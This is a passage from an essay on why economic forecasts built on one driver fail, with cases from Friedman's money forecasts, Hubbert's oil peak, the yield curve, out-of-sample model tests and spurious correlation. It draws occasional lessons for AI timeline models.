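Friedman switched to M1 partly because it had fit the data well. From 1981, national income growth had followed M1 growth unusually closely, one quarter behind. Nelson confirms that the correlation was real, but it lasted only a few years. M2 would have been a much better guide, since it grew by 7.5% a year from early 1983 to early 1988, while national income, before adjusting for inflation, grew by 7.4%. Friedman went back to M2 in 1986.

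Bordo (2026), in *The Future of Monetarism after Milton Friedman*, argues that the high inflation of the 1970s, and the effort to end it, led to new financial products and looser regulation, which changed how much money people wanted to hold. If monetarists are right that fast money growth caused that inflation, then money growth eventually damaged the link that they used to forecast from it.

Unlike Friedman, the monetarist William Barnett correctly forecast that inflation would not surge, according to the economics blog The Money Illusion. Barnett had devised an index that weights each kind of money by the interest people give up by holding it, so an account that pays almost as much as a Treasury bill counts for very little. Bordo and others have since used such indexes to recover a stable relation between money and spending, but they built their models knowing which earlier ones had failed.

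In November 2010, while the Federal Reserve was creating money to buy bonds, 24 economists, investors and commentators warned its chairman in the Manhattan Institute's *An Open Letter to Ben Bernanke* that the purchases "risk currency debasement and inflation". This warning is harder to score than the previous one because they gave no number or date, and a risk can be real even if nothing comes of it. Consumer prices rose by a little under 2% a year on average from 2011 to 2019. The bond purchases mostly added to the reserves that banks hold at the Federal Reserve, and the broader stock of money grew much more slowly.

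In 2020 the broader measures also grew rapidly, partly because the government sent payments directly to households. Ireland (2022) reports in *What Would Milton Friedman Say about the Recent Surge in Money Growth?* that M2 grew at annualized rates above 20% for much of that year. By April 2022, when he wrote, M2 was more than 36% above its end-2019 level. Consumer price inflation reached 9.1% in June 2022. Bordo calls the money figures "a clear red flag" that central banks ignored.

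Monetarists deserve credit for this, because many forecasters who ignored money expected inflation to stay low or pass quickly. But monetarists were right mainly about the direction of inflation. Consumer prices rose by about 15% between the end of 2019 and the middle of 2022, less than half as much as M2. A forecast that prices would rise in proportion to money would have greatly overestimated inflation over that period, although prices kept rising afterwards. Bordo and his colleagues do not attribute all of the inflation to money, since their model also includes supply-chain problems.

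### Hubbert and American oil

In 1956, M. King Hubbert, a geologist at Shell, presented his paper *Nuclear Energy and the Fossil Fuels* to an oil industry meeting. He started from the fact that oil production in any region begins at zero, must eventually return to zero, and cannot add up to more than the region's recoverable oil. If you estimate that amount and extend the production record into a smooth, hill-shaped curve with that area under it, the peak can't be very far from a particular date.

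Hubbert used two estimates of the total recoverable oil in the United States, excluding Alaska. He calculated that production would peak around 1965 if the total was 150 billion barrels, or around 1970, at about 3 billion barrels a year, if it was 200 billion, which he considered optimistic. Adding a third to the total delayed the peak by only five years, because production was already high and growing.

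American production peaked in 1970 at about 3.5 billion barrels, some 17% above the higher curve, and then declined for most of the next four decades. Hubbert's US forecast was impressive, since many people in the industry had dismissed it and extending the upward trend of the 1950s would have missed the peak. His world forecast was less accurate. He expected global production to peak around 2000 at about 12.5 billion barrels a year, but the world produced about twice that much in 2000 and output kept growing.

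The decline in American oil production also ended. Production fell from 9.6 million barrels a day in 1970 to about 5 million in 2008, then passed the old record in 2018 and reached 12.9 million in 2023. A symmetrical (logistic) curve using Hubbert's higher estimate of total recoverable oil and its peak gives about 1.3 million barrels a day for 2023, a tenth of the actual figure. Cumulative production has also passed the 200 billion barrels he estimated, so that estimate was too low.

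Geologists had long known that shale and similar dense rocks contained oil, but it flowed too slowly for ordinary wells to be profitable. Oil prices rose from around $30 a barrel in 2003 to a peak of more than $140 in 2008. By then, companies drilling for natural gas in Texas had learned to drill sideways through shale and crack it with high-pressure water and sand. High prices made it worthwhile to try the same methods on oil in North Dakota and Texas. Practice then lowered the cost, and the industry shrank when prices collapsed after 2014 but later recovered. The amount of recoverable oil depends on prices and drilling methods, whereas Hubbert treated it as a fact of geology.

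The scarcity of American oil only partly explained the high prices. Oil trades on a world market, and growing demand from China and other countries also pushed prices up. High prices did not always raise American production either. Oil prices quadrupled in 1973–74 and rose steeply again at the end of the decade, which set off a drilling boom, but production outside Alaska never regained its 1970 level in that period. Shale raised production only when high prices coincided with a workable way to extract the oil.

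### The inverted yield curve

Governments usually pay more interest on a ten-year bond than on a three-month bill. When short-term rates are higher, the yield curve is "inverted". This often happens when a central bank has raised short-term rates to slow the economy and investors expect it to cut them later because business will be weak. Inversion can also do some harm itself by making lending less profitable, since banks borrow for short periods and lend for longer ones.

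Every American recession from 1969 to 2020 followed an inversion of the yield curve, usually by six months to two years. The only clear false alarm before 2022 came in 1966, when the economy slowed without entering a recession. But this record covers only eight recessions, and the one in 2020 probably should not count as a success, because bond investors in 2019 could not have foreseen the pandemic.

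Starting in early 2022, the Federal Reserve raised short-term rates from near zero to above 5%. The ten-year yield fell below the two-year yield in July 2022 and below the three-month yield that autumn, and it mostly stayed below both until the second half of 2024. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York publishes a recession model whose only input is the gap between ten-year and three-month rates. In May 2023, the model's estimated probability that the economy would be in recession a year later was about 70%.

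No recession began during the inversion, and the economy grew by close to 3% in both 2023 and 2024. A single miss doesn't refute a 70% probability, since about three in ten such forecasts should end without a recession. It is stronger evidence against the popular claim that a recession always follows an inverted curve.

Investors' expectations may be part of the explanation. Inflation was unusually high in 2022, so investors could expect the Federal Reserve to cut rates as inflation fell, even if the economy stayed healthy. That would invert the curve without any forecast of recession. The Federal Reserve's large bond holdings also probably kept long-term rates lower, which makes an inversion more likely.

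Other explanations concern why the economy withstood high rates. Many homeowners had fixed their mortgages at around 3% in 2020 and 2021, and many large companies had long-term loans at similarly low rates, so the increases reached them slowly. Households still had savings from the pandemic, and the government was running a deficit of about 6% of GDP. All of these explanations are plausible, but economists cannot tell from one episode how much each contributed.

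Campbell Harvey, whose 1986 doctoral thesis introduced the yield curve as a predictor of growth, suggested in January 2023 that its recession warning might be a false alarm. One of his reasons was that the indicator had become famous. Companies that see the warning may borrow less and avoid hiring people they would later have to dismiss, which leaves them less exposed when rates rise. This explanation is hard to test, and the same caution could also cause a recession by reducing spending.

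### Forces that the driver set off

Errors in projecting the driver explain little of this record. Only Hubbert's case includes a large one, and he still forecast the peak well.

| Driver | Was the driver right? | What went wrong with the link | Was the omitted force a response to the driver? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending, 1945 | Nearly; it fell further than expected | Consumers and businesses spent more than the fitted relations implied | Yes: war spending had postponed private purchases |
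| Money, 1982–85 | Yes, but M1 was a poor choice of measure | The rise in velocity stopped | Largely: inflation led to new accounts, and its decline lowered interest rates |
| Recoverable oil, 1956 | No; the total was too low | Output rose again after a long decline | Partly: scarcity contributed to high prices, which paid for new methods |
| Yield curve, 2022–24 | Yes; forecasters observed it directly | No recession followed the inversion | Perhaps: companies may have heeded the warning |

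A forecaster who holds everything else constant assumes that the rest of the economy will not react to the driver. This may do little harm while the driver moves within its usual range, but it is a much worse assumption when the driver moves a long way, which is also when people most want a forecast. By 1945, the military spending that made the coming cut so large had also kept households and businesses from buying what they wanted for years. A relation fitted to 1929–40 could not capture the effect of this pent-up demand because it did not yet exist.

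Past data can also fail to show a response that was too expensive at the time. Before drillers could profitably produce oil from shale, a higher oil price led to only a little more oil from ordinary fields, so a statistician would have measured a weak supply response. That estimate would have been correct then but useless for forecasting supply in 2015.

Forecasters can expect a response without knowing when it will come. Private spending replaced much of the lost military spending within months, and the velocity of M1 departed from its earlier trend within a couple of years of the fall in inflation, but American oil production took 48 years to pass its 1970 peak. Someone who argued in 1975 that high prices would eventually push production above Hubbert's curve would have been right about the mechanism, but would have forecast the next thirty years less accurately than the curve did.

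## Tests of many economic models on later data

Famous failures don't show how often this kind of forecast goes wrong. Economists can estimate this better by testing the leading models of one quantity, including forgotten ones, on the same later data against the same benchmark. They have done this for exchange rates, share returns and inflation, choosing models because other economists had published and used them, not because the models had failed. Many of the models have several drivers, so the tests also show whether extra drivers help.

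Researchers can test a forecasting model on past data instead of waiting decades for results. They estimate the model using only the data up to a past date, make a forecast, then move forward one period and repeat. Stock and Watson (2008), in *Phillips Curve Inflation Forecasts*, describe this as simulating the experience of a forecaster at the time. The method can produce dozens or hundreds of forecasts from one model instead of a single famous one, although hindsight can still affect which model researchers choose to test.

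### Scoring a model against a benchmark

The usual in-sample R² is the share of past variation that a fitted model accounts for. The out-of-sample R² compares forecasts instead:

out-of-sample R² = 1 − (model's squared errors ÷ naive benchmark's squared errors)

A perfect model scores 100%, and a model as accurate as the benchmark scores zero. Suppose shares return 8%, 2%, 6% and 4% in four successive years. The benchmark is the historical average, held at 5% for simplicity.

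| Year | Actual | Average | Squared error | Model | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 5 | 9 | 7 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 9 | 3 | 1 |
| 3 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 0 |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 10 | 36 |
| Total | | | 20 | | 38 |

The out-of-sample R² is 1 − 38/20 = −0.9, or −90%. The model was closer in three years out of four, but squaring the errors gives a lot of weight to the bad miss in year 4. If the model had forecast 5% that year, its score would have been +85%.

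An ordinary regression cannot have an R² below zero on the data used to fit it, because setting the driver's coefficient to zero would predict the average, which gives an R² of zero. On new data, R² can be negative by any amount.

### Exchange rates

In the 1970s, economists had several respectable theories of exchange rates. One prediction was that the dollar would lose value against the mark if the American money supply grew faster than the German one. Meese and Rogoff (1983), in *Empirical Exchange Rate Models of the Seventies*, tested three of the leading models on the dollar's value against the mark, the pound, the yen and a weighted average of ten currencies.

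All three models used relative money supplies, incomes and interest rates as drivers. The first assumed that the prices of goods adjust immediately, while the second let them adjust slowly and added expected inflation. The third also included trade balances. Meese and Rogoff used monthly data from March 1973, when the major currencies began to float, to June 1981. Starting in November 1976, they re-estimated each model every month and forecast one, three, six and twelve months ahead. They also tried statistical methods that used only past exchange rates, and a system of equations that combined the exchange rate with all the drivers.

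Their benchmark was a random walk, which here means a forecast that the exchange rate will stay where it is today. In the main comparison, none of the models had a smaller typical error than the random walk for any currency at any horizon. The table gives typical errors in percent for forecasts twelve months ahead, from a version of the test that used price levels in place of money supplies and had similar results. (The typical error is the square root of the average squared error.)

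| Dollar against | No change | Immediate price adjustment | Slow price adjustment | Slow adjustment and trade balances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mark | 13.0 | 15.3 | 16.9 | 17.5 |
| Yen | 18.3 | 21.8 | 20.6 | 20.7 |
| Pound | 10.0 | 12.5 | 12.3 | 14.8 |
| Ten currencies | 8.7 | 10.5 | 9.5 | 9.5 |

The simplest model's errors for the mark correspond to an out-of-sample R² of about −38%. The random walk also forecast poorly, with a typical error of 18% for the yen, but the models were worse.

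Meese and Rogoff had also given the models a large advantage. A real forecaster predicting the June 1980 exchange rate in June 1979 would have had to predict money supplies, incomes and interest rates for June 1980 too. Meese and Rogoff used the actual figures. The models still failed, so the errors came from the link between the drivers and the exchange rate, or from forces the models left out, and not from predicting the drivers badly.

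The models also had information that traders lacked, since no trader in 1979 knew the money supply of 1980. This makes their failure harder to excuse. Traders act on predictable changes in a currency, so it should be hard to forecast one from public information alone. But a model that correctly linked the money supply to exchange rates should have used the later data to forecast better than "no change", unless exchange rates depend mostly on expectations about the more distant future, which the models may have captured badly.

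The link might have been right in form but badly estimated, because Meese and Rogoff had only a few years of data and central banks also react to exchange rates. They tested this in a companion paper, *The Out-of-Sample Failure of Empirical Exchange Rate Models* (1983). Instead of estimating the strength of each driver, they tried a range of plausible values from theory and earlier research, which gave 150 versions of the first model, 330 of the second and 660 of the third. At horizons under twelve months, no version beat the random walk for any of the three currencies.

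They could not identify a single cause. One possible cause was the demand for money, which had become unstable in the United States in the mid-1970s, several years before it caused Milton Friedman's inflation forecasts to fail. They also pointed out that a relationship that changes over time is, in a sense, a case of an omitted variable, since something must have changed it.

Later economists have reported more success. Molodtsova and Papell, in *Out-of-Sample Exchange Rate Predictability with Taylor Rule Fundamentals* (2009), used drivers that central banks consider when they set interest rates, and found that these helped predict short-term exchange rates against the dollar for 11 of 12 currencies. Engel and Wu, in *Exchange Rate Models Are Better than You Think* (2024), found that a standard model fits the dollar well in this century, although it fitted badly in the 1970s and 1980s. They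 attribute the improvement to more consistent monetary policy. If they are right, the link between the model's drivers and the dollar strengthened after policy changed, too late to appear in Meese and Rogoff's data.

In *The Continuing Puzzle of Short Horizon Exchange Rate Forecasting* (2008), Rogoff and Stavrakeva argued that many of these successes depended on misinterpreted tests or on the choice of years. Several popular tests check whether a driver has any predictive value. A driver can pass such a test even when the model's forecasts are worse than the random walk's, because the errors in estimating a weak effect can outweigh the benefit of including it.

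### Share returns

Goyal and Welch applied the same approach to the American stock market. In the 2008 version of their study, they tried to predict how much more the S&P 500 would return than safe government bills. They collected the drivers researchers had proposed, such as dividends relative to share prices, interest rates, inflation and business investment, with some data going back to 1872. For each driver, they started forecasting after the first 20 years of data and compared each forecast with the average return up to that point.

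Most of the drivers had no statistically significant relation to the following year's returns even in-sample, although researchers had published them as predictors. Of the drivers with a significant in-sample relation, only the proportion of new company financing that came from issuing shares also had a positive out-of-sample R². Its out-of-sample R² was 2%, but −15% over the last 30 years of the data.

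Goyal and Welch also tried a regression on nearly all the drivers at once. Its R², after a penalty for the number of drivers, was 13.8% in-sample and −139% out-of-sample. Its typical error was about 6 percentage points a year larger than that of the historical average. For five-year returns, the in-sample R² rose to 41% and the out-of-sample R² fell to −500%.

One driver shows how easily hindsight can get into a test. In 2001, Lettau and Ludvigson combined consumption, wealth and income into a single measure, using a formula estimated from the full set of data. With that formula, Goyal and Welch got an out-of-sample R² of 17%. When they re-estimated it each year from the data available at the time, the R² dropped to −4%.

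Defenders of these models replied that tests on later data are weak. A forecaster with only 20 years of data estimates the link imprecisely, so even a real effect may produce poor forecasts. Campbell and Thompson (2005), in *Predicting the Equity Premium Out of Sample*, showed that a driver with a real, stable effect on returns is quite likely to forecast later data badly for a long time. One bad decade is therefore not enough to refute a model. But if imprecise estimates were the main problem, forecasts should have improved as the data accumulated. Goyal and Welch found instead that the models tended to do well early and badly late, and that many owed much of their apparent success to the oil shock of 1973 to 1975. This pattern fits a link that changed or never existed better than it fits imprecise estimates.

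Campbell and Thompson also proposed two rules for improving these forecasts. If the estimated effect of a driver has the opposite sign to the one theory predicts, the forecaster ignores the driver and uses the historical average. If a model predicts that shares will return less than safe assets, the forecaster raises the predicted return to match that of safe assets, because investors would not hold risky shares for less. With these rules, most drivers that fitted the past did better than the historical average. The gains were small, though Campbell and Thompson considered them large enough to matter to an investor. The journal version of their paper, *Predicting Excess Stock Returns Out of Sample* (2008), reports even better results when a valuation model supplies the average return, which is hard to estimate from a few decades of volatile data.

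Goyal and Welch tried the two rules on monthly data and found them less helpful. Of the eleven drivers with a significant in-sample relation, seven had a negative out-of-sample R² even with the rules. For one measure of dividends, the rule against negative predictions replaced the model's prediction in 54% of months. Still, a restriction from outside the data can prevent absurd forecasts. A similar rule would have stopped Mankiw and Weil from assuming that real house prices drop 6% a year whenever demand is flat.

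Researchers kept proposing new drivers. Goyal, Welch and Zafirov (2024) examined 29 of them, from 26 papers published after the earlier study, in *A Comprehensive 2022 Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction*. Their data ran to the end of 2021 and included the years in which the original researchers had found their results, which should have favored the drivers. More than a third were no longer significant even in-sample, and half of the rest performed poorly out-of-sample, leaving at most nine or ten.

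A few drivers still did reasonably well on both measures. An earlier draft, *A Comprehensive Look at the Empirical Performance of Equity Premium Prediction II*, lists the results for each driver on data up to 2020. The best driver was a measure of company profits not yet received in cash, with an out-of-sample R² of 12% to 17% for annual returns, depending on how the years were divided. The financing measure, the only success in the earlier annual test, now scored below zero. Some of the drivers that did well may really predict returns, but with 46 old and new drivers tested, two or three would pass a conventional 5% significance test by chance even if none worked.

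### Inflation and unemployment

Exchange rates and share prices respond to what investors expect, which makes them unusually hard to forecast. Inflation is a better comparison for AI capability because it is not an asset that people can buy and resell later. One of the oldest ways to forecast inflation uses unemployment as the driver. When unemployment is low, employers raise wages to attract workers, and prices then rise too. Economists call this relation the Phillips curve. In its modern form, inflation rises when unemployment is below some normal level and falls when unemployment is above that level.

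*Are Phillips Curves Useful for Forecasting Inflation?* (Atkeson and Ohanian, 2001) compared Phillips curve forecasts with a naive forecast that inflation over the next year will be the same as over the last. It tested 264 versions, which differed in the measure of inflation, the measure of economic activity and the number of past values in the equation. According to Stock and Watson, the typical errors of these versions from 1984 to 1999 ranged from 0.99 to 1.94 times those of the naive forecast. Forecasts by the Federal Reserve's staff, who also use judgement and many other data, had 1.01 times the naive error from 1984 to 1996.

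The relation had been much stronger before. Clement (2001), in *The Magic's Gone*, explains that an unemployment rate of 4% pointed to a rise in inflation of about one percentage point over the next year in data from 1960 to 1983, but only a quarter of a point in data from 1984 to 1999. Even a careful estimate made in 1983 would have overstated the rise for the next 15 years. The San Francisco Fed (2002), in *Can the Phillips Curve Help Forecast Inflation?*, estimated the relation over successive 15-year periods. In one period, an extra percentage point of unemployment went with a fall in inflation of 1.17 points, and in another with a tiny rise.

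Atkeson and Ohanian concluded that economists should give up looking for a better forecasting model of this kind. Later evidence is more mixed. According to the San Francisco Fed, a 2002 study by Fisher, Liu and Zhou found that unemployment-based forecasts beat the naive one from 1977 to 1984. Their model also correctly predicted whether inflation would rise or fall 60% to 70% of the time, while Atkeson and Ohanian had found the models they tested no better than a coin flip.

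Stock and Watson ran 192 forecasting procedures on five measures of inflation, using data from 1953 to 2008. They concluded that forecasts based on economic activity are "episodic", beating a good statistical benchmark in some periods and losing to it in others. A researcher could therefore make these forecasts look better or worse than the benchmark by choosing the years. The choice of benchmark mattered too. Before 2001, economists had usually compared these models with a regression on past inflation. After 1984, that regression did about as well as the unemployment models, but Atkeson and Ohanian's simpler benchmark beat both.

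Inflation models based on asset prices or the stock of money seem to be even less stable than those based on economic activity, according to *Inflation Forecasting*, a paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research.

However, Stock and Watson were reluctant to tell forecasters to ignore unemployment. If unemployment were expected to jump by two percentage points next quarter, the statistical evidence suggests leaving the inflation forecast unchanged, but they suspected that most practitioners would lower it. The United States had only one recession from 1984 to 1999, and it was fairly mild. It is hard to detect whether a driver improves forecasts when it barely moves, so a test on calm years may underestimate how useful it would be in a severe recession.

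### Longer horizons

Most of these tests cover forecasts of one month to one year, while many AI timeline models forecast five years ahead or more. Slow drivers may predict better over longer periods, because their effects add up while the effects of unrelated news partly cancel out. Suppose a driver pushes an exchange rate up by 0.2% a month, and unrelated news moves it up or down by about 3% a month. After one month, the typical effect of the news is 15 times as large as the push. After 36 months, the push has added up to 7.2%, while the typical effect of the news has grown only sixfold, to 18%, which is 2.5 times as large as the push.

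Some results fit this reasoning. In Fisher, Liu and Zhou's study, the unemployment-based model consistently beat the naive forecast two years ahead. In Meese and Rogoff's companion paper, the best versions of the three exchange rate models had typical errors 30% to 50% smaller than the random walk's at 36 months. But Meese and Rogoff picked these versions after seeing the results, and the best version changed from one horizon to the next. They called the findings "essentially in-sample". Their data also covered only 100 months, too short for three separate three-year periods.

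Goyal and Welch found that business investment relative to the existing stock of buildings and equipment predicted five-year share returns with an out-of-sample R² of 13%. In 1997 this ratio predicted slightly negative returns for 1998 to 2002, while the historical average predicted a large gain. Shares then did much worse than Treasury bills. Goyal and Welch called the result promising but hesitated to endorse it, because they had fewer than eight separate five-year periods to test and much of the success came from predicting one crash. The ratio still had a positive score for quarterly returns in the draft with data to 2020, which is some independent support.

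A small sample can also make failures look worse than they are. Stock and Watson mention that the period from 1990 to 2003 contains only 14 separate one-year inflation forecasts. Clark and McCracken found in 2006 that much of the poor performance of one group of Phillips curve models in those years could have been bad luck. There are too few separate decades to test ten-year forecasts well, so we don't know whether the failures seen at short horizons would also occur in ten-year forecasts.

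### Why more drivers can make forecasts worse

Adding a missing driver to a single-driver model can make its forecasts worse, because the forecaster has to estimate the driver's effect, and every estimate contains some error. Suppose someone has 40 years of independent data and ten drivers that are random noise. On average, a regression on all ten will appear to explain about 26% of the past variation, because it fits accidents in the data. On new data, its squared errors will on average be about 36% larger than those from using the historical average as the forecast. With one noise driver, the regression would appear to explain about 3% of the past variation, and its squared errors on new data would be about 3% larger.

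Adding a real driver to a model brings in information but also estimation error, so it helps if the driver's effect is large and steady compared with that error. Meese and Rogoff's third exchange rate model added trade balances to the second and did not forecast notably better. Their system of equations forecast better when they reduced it from seven variables to six. In Goyal and Welch's study, the regression with nearly all the drivers fit past data better than any other that used only information available at the time, but its forecasts were among the worst.

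Letting past performance choose the drivers does not help much. Goyal and Welch also tested a procedure that considered every combination of drivers and each year used the combination with the smallest forecast errors so far. Its out-of-sample R² for annual returns was −22.5%.

Averaging forecasts has worked better. In *Out-of-Sample Equity Premium Prediction* (2010), Rapach, Strauss and Zhou made a separate forecast from each of 15 of Goyal and Welch's drivers and took the simple average. For quarterly returns from 1965 to 2005, the out-of-sample R² was about 3.6%, although most of the drivers did poorly alone. Each single-driver forecast adjusts the historical average return up or down. The combined forecast includes a fifteenth of each adjustment, so if one driver wrongly adds 15 percentage points, the combined forecast rises by only one. The forecaster also doesn't have to estimate any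 weights.

Averaging forecasts has worked less consistently elsewhere. Meese and Rogoff used past data to estimate the best weights for combining seven exchange rate forecasts, but the combination never beat the random walk. Some pairs of forecasts beat it, but none did for more than one exchange rate. Stock and Watson describe a thorough 2007 study of inflation forecasts by Ang, Bekaert and Wei, in which combined forecasts did not consistently beat individual ones. They call this puzzling because other researchers had reported success with combined forecasts.

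Forecasters can also compress many series into one index, which leaves only a few effects to estimate. Stock and Watson cite a review of 46 studies in which such models tended to beat small ones. But Atkeson and Ohanian did not beat their naive forecast using an index of 85 measures of economic activity.

The number of parameters in a model is therefore a poor guide to its quality. This applies both to METR's AI timeline model, which has eight, and to the AI Futures Project's, which has 33. Averaging several models doesn't guarantee a good forecast either, because it removes only the errors that differ between them. For example, the average of Mankiw and Weil's forecast for real house prices and that of their critic Hendershott is a fall of about 30%, but prices rose.

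## Why few observations make a weak model look strong

A model with one slow-moving driver can fit decades of data and pass the usual statistical tests even when the data provide little evidence for it. The standard tests assume that each observation adds new information, but the average age of a population barely changes from one year to the next, so another year of data mostly repeats the last one. Similarly, measuring an adult's height every day for 57 days produces 57 numbers but information about only one person.

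### Effective sample size

The statistician M. S. Bartlett published a formula in 1935 for how many independent observations two slow-moving series are worth, when the question is whether they are correlated:

effective sample size = n × (1 − ρ₁ρ₂) ÷ (1 + ρ₁ρ₂)

Here n is the number of observations, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the correlations of each series with its own previous value. A ρ of 0 means last year's value doesn't help predict this year's, while a ρ close to 1 means the two values are nearly the same. With 57 yearly observations and a ρ of 0.95 for both series, ρ₁ρ₂ is 0.9025, so the effective sample size is 57 × 0.0975 ÷ 1.9025, or about 3.

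Two unrelated series will still show some correlation by chance. Its typical size is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the effective sample size.

| ρ of both series | What 57 years are worth | Typical correlation by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0.13 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 13 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 6 | 0.41 |
| 0.95 | 3 | 0.59 |

Liu and Spiegel found a correlation of about 0.78 between age structure and share valuations. That is six times the typical chance correlation in the first row, but only 1.3 times the one in the last row.

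The value of 0.95 is an illustration. Ang and Maddaloni (2005), in *Do Demographic Changes Affect Risk Premiums?*, put ρ above 0.99 for three measures of the age of the American population over the twentieth century, but share valuations are less persistent. The formula is also rough for short records. Bretherton and colleagues (1999), in *The effective number of spatial degrees of freedom of a time-varying field*, warn that researchers must estimate ρ from the single series they are testing, which can leave the effective sample size quite uncertain.

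In *Effective degrees of freedom of the Pearson's correlation coefficient under autocorrelation*, Afyouni, Smith and Nichols (2019) compared activity in one region of a resting person's brain with activity in 114 regions of a different person's brain. About 5% of these meaningless correlations should have passed an ordinary 5% significance test, but about 35% did. After they corrected for the slow movement of the signals, 2.6% passed.

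Because the formula multiplies the two correlations, a slow-moving driver does little to reduce the effective number of observations if the outcome is uncorrelated from one year to the next. When ρ₂ is 0, 57 years of data still count as 57 independent observations. Yearly share returns are nearly uncorrelated in this way, but the price-earnings ratio is not, so a test of whether population age affects returns is more trustworthy than a test of whether it affects the level of share prices.

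### One baby boom

Poterba (2001) applied this reasoning to the baby boom in *Demographic Structure and Asset Returns*. He wrote that yearly data may overstate the "effective degrees of freedom" (here, roughly the effective sample size) because the United States has had only one baby boom since World War II. He left open whether fifty years of prices during that boom "represent one observation or fifty".

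Poterba related yearly share returns to five measures of population age over three different periods. Only one of the 15 estimates was statistically significant, and it implied that returns rise as the population gets older. He found more of a pattern in Treasury bill returns, but it was unstable. A higher median age went with lower returns in 1926–1975 and higher returns in 1947–1999.

Other countries have had their own changes in birth rates, so they might supply the missing observations. In Poterba's data, a larger share of people aged 40 to 64 was associated with lower Treasury bill returns in the United States, higher returns in Canada and no clear difference in the United Kingdom.

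Ang and Maddaloni assembled about a century of data for the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, Germany and France, and thirty years of data for 15 countries. In the United States, a faster rise in the average age of adults tended to precede higher share returns relative to safe assets, although the relation was weak. In Japan, it tended to precede lower ones. When they pooled the countries, they found a significant effect, with lower relative returns after the retired share of the population had grown faster. This is some of the better evidence that demography matters to markets, but they called the result "somewhat surprising" because standard theory predicts the opposite.

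Brooks (2006), in *Demographic Change and Asset Prices*, studied 16 countries, most with data going back to the 1910s or 1920s. When he assumed that age affects share prices the same way in every country, he found the pattern the baby boom story predicts, with high prices when many people are middle-aged and low prices when many are very old. The data strongly rejected that assumption. When he let the effect differ by country, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand showed nearly the reverse, with higher share prices when more people were old.

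Brooks's American estimates therefore implied that share prices would rise as the baby boomers aged. Five years later, Liu and Spiegel used the same ageing to forecast a fall. Prices did rise, but this only weakly supports Brooks's estimates, since they come from much the same population history. Brooks thought it "highly unlikely" that the estimates would stay stable.

Adding countries also helps less if they share a history. Brooks pointed out that the Second World War and the recovery from it affected births across the rich world, so his 16 countries are not 16 independent cases. Ang and Maddaloni were more optimistic, because they found that the ages of their five populations followed similar long trends but had only loosely related yearly growth rates. In their simulations, pooling the five countries was almost as informative as using five times as many years of American data.

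### Unrelated series that seem related

A random walk is a series in which each value equals the previous one plus a random step, such as a running count of heads minus tails. Granger and Newbold (1974), in *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long, and regressed one series in each pair on the other. At the 5% significance level, about five pairs should have shown a significant relation, but about three-quarters did.

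The average t-statistic was 4.5, when theory for independent observations predicts about 0.8. Granger and Newbold calculated that a researcher comparing two such series should demand a t-statistic of 11.2 instead of the usual 2. In 11 of the 100 pairs the t-statistic was above 9, the level that Mankiw and Weil reported for housing demand and house prices. (The comparison is rough, because their equation also included a time trend and other drivers.)

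Adding more unrelated drivers made the false relation look stronger. With five unrelated random walks as drivers, the test found a relation 96% of the time. The regression seemed to explain 59% of the variation on average, even after the usual penalty for the number of drivers, compared with 26% with one driver.

This happens because a random walk drifts away from its starting point and can stay away for a long time, so 50 steps may contain only one or two large movements. Two such series will usually seem to move together or in opposite directions. Collecting more years of data does not solve the problem, because a longer walk also wanders further. The econometric software maker Estima notes in its documentation that the t-statistic does not shrink towards zero as the sample grows.

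Relating yearly changes instead of levels often helps. When Granger and Newbold did this with their random walks, the false relations appeared only 2% to 10% of the time. They also cited a study of British consumption from 1947 to 1962 that used the money stock and one category of spending as drivers. The regression explained 99% of the variation when run on levels but none when run on changes.

*The Impact of Population Aging on Financial Markets* (Poterba, 2004) found a similar contrast in American data from 1926 to 2003. Share prices were significantly higher relative to dividends when more of the population was aged 40 to 64, but the relation was no longer significant when he compared changes in the two instead of their levels.

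A real relation can still fail a test on changes. If population age affects share prices slowly, year-to-year noise can easily hide the effect. Brooks expected tests on price levels to overstate the effect of age and tests on returns to understate it.

Forecasters who use long-horizon returns can run into the same trouble. Suppose someone has 50 years of share returns and calculates the five-year return starting in each year. This gives 46 returns but only ten five-year periods that don't overlap. The returns for 2000–2004 and 2001–2005 have four years in common, so a single crash can lower five of the 46 returns. Even if yearly returns are independent, neighbouring five-year returns have a correlation of about 0.8. If the driver also changes slowly, it can seem related to the returns even when it isn't.

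Ang and Maddaloni report that one widely used correction for overlap can still give false positives more than 40% of the time at long horizons, when the intended rate is 5%. Poterba avoided overlap by using 14 separate five-year periods and found no effect of population age on share returns. Ang and Maddaloni preferred to keep all the overlapping data and use a more reliable correction.

### Trying many versions

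A researcher who wants to relate population age to share prices has to choose an age ratio, a starting year and a type of curve. Four ratios, three starting years and two types of curve give 24 versions. If each had an independent 5% chance of looking significant by accident, the chance that at least one would is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or 71%. The versions use overlapping data, which lowers that figure, but two unrelated slow-moving series have far more than a 5% chance of looking related, which raises it.

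Coen, Gomme and Kendall reported in 1969 that British car production six quarters earlier and commodity prices seven quarters earlier could forecast the Financial Times share index. Their t-statistics were 14.1 and −9.9, from 51 quarters of data. They had chosen the delays by looking for the strongest correlations, and had done much of the early work by sliding graphs on transparencies over one another until the curves matched. Box and Newbold re-examined the result in *Some Comments on a Paper of Coen, Gomme and Kendall* (1971).

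Box and Newbold re-estimated the equation without assuming that its errors were independent from quarter to quarter, and neither driver remained significant. A forecast of no change was also more accurate at five of the six horizons they tested. They noticed that the data contained even stronger correlations in the other direction, so the same method could have suggested that share prices forecast car production.

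Then they generated five unrelated random walks. For each of the ten possible pairs, they shifted one series in time relative to the other to find the best match. All ten matches were statistically significant at the 5% level.

Researchers can also collectively search for a measure that fits, without anyone intending to. Poterba warned in 2004 that the few age measures that give significant results may become the standard choice for later studies, which then seem to confirm one another. A full count of the versions tried would include those that earlier researchers dropped.

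Poterba also describes a study by Diane Macunovich that used nearly a dozen age groups at once to explain stock returns since World War II. When he applied similar equations to years that weren't used to fit them, they predicted implausibly large gains and losses.

The choice of curve matters most in a forecast, because two curves can fit past data about equally well but diverge in the future. This happens with competing curves for the length of tasks that AI systems can complete.

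### A driver that moves with something else

Suppose an outcome y really depends on two things, the driver x and an omitted force z:

y = ax + bz

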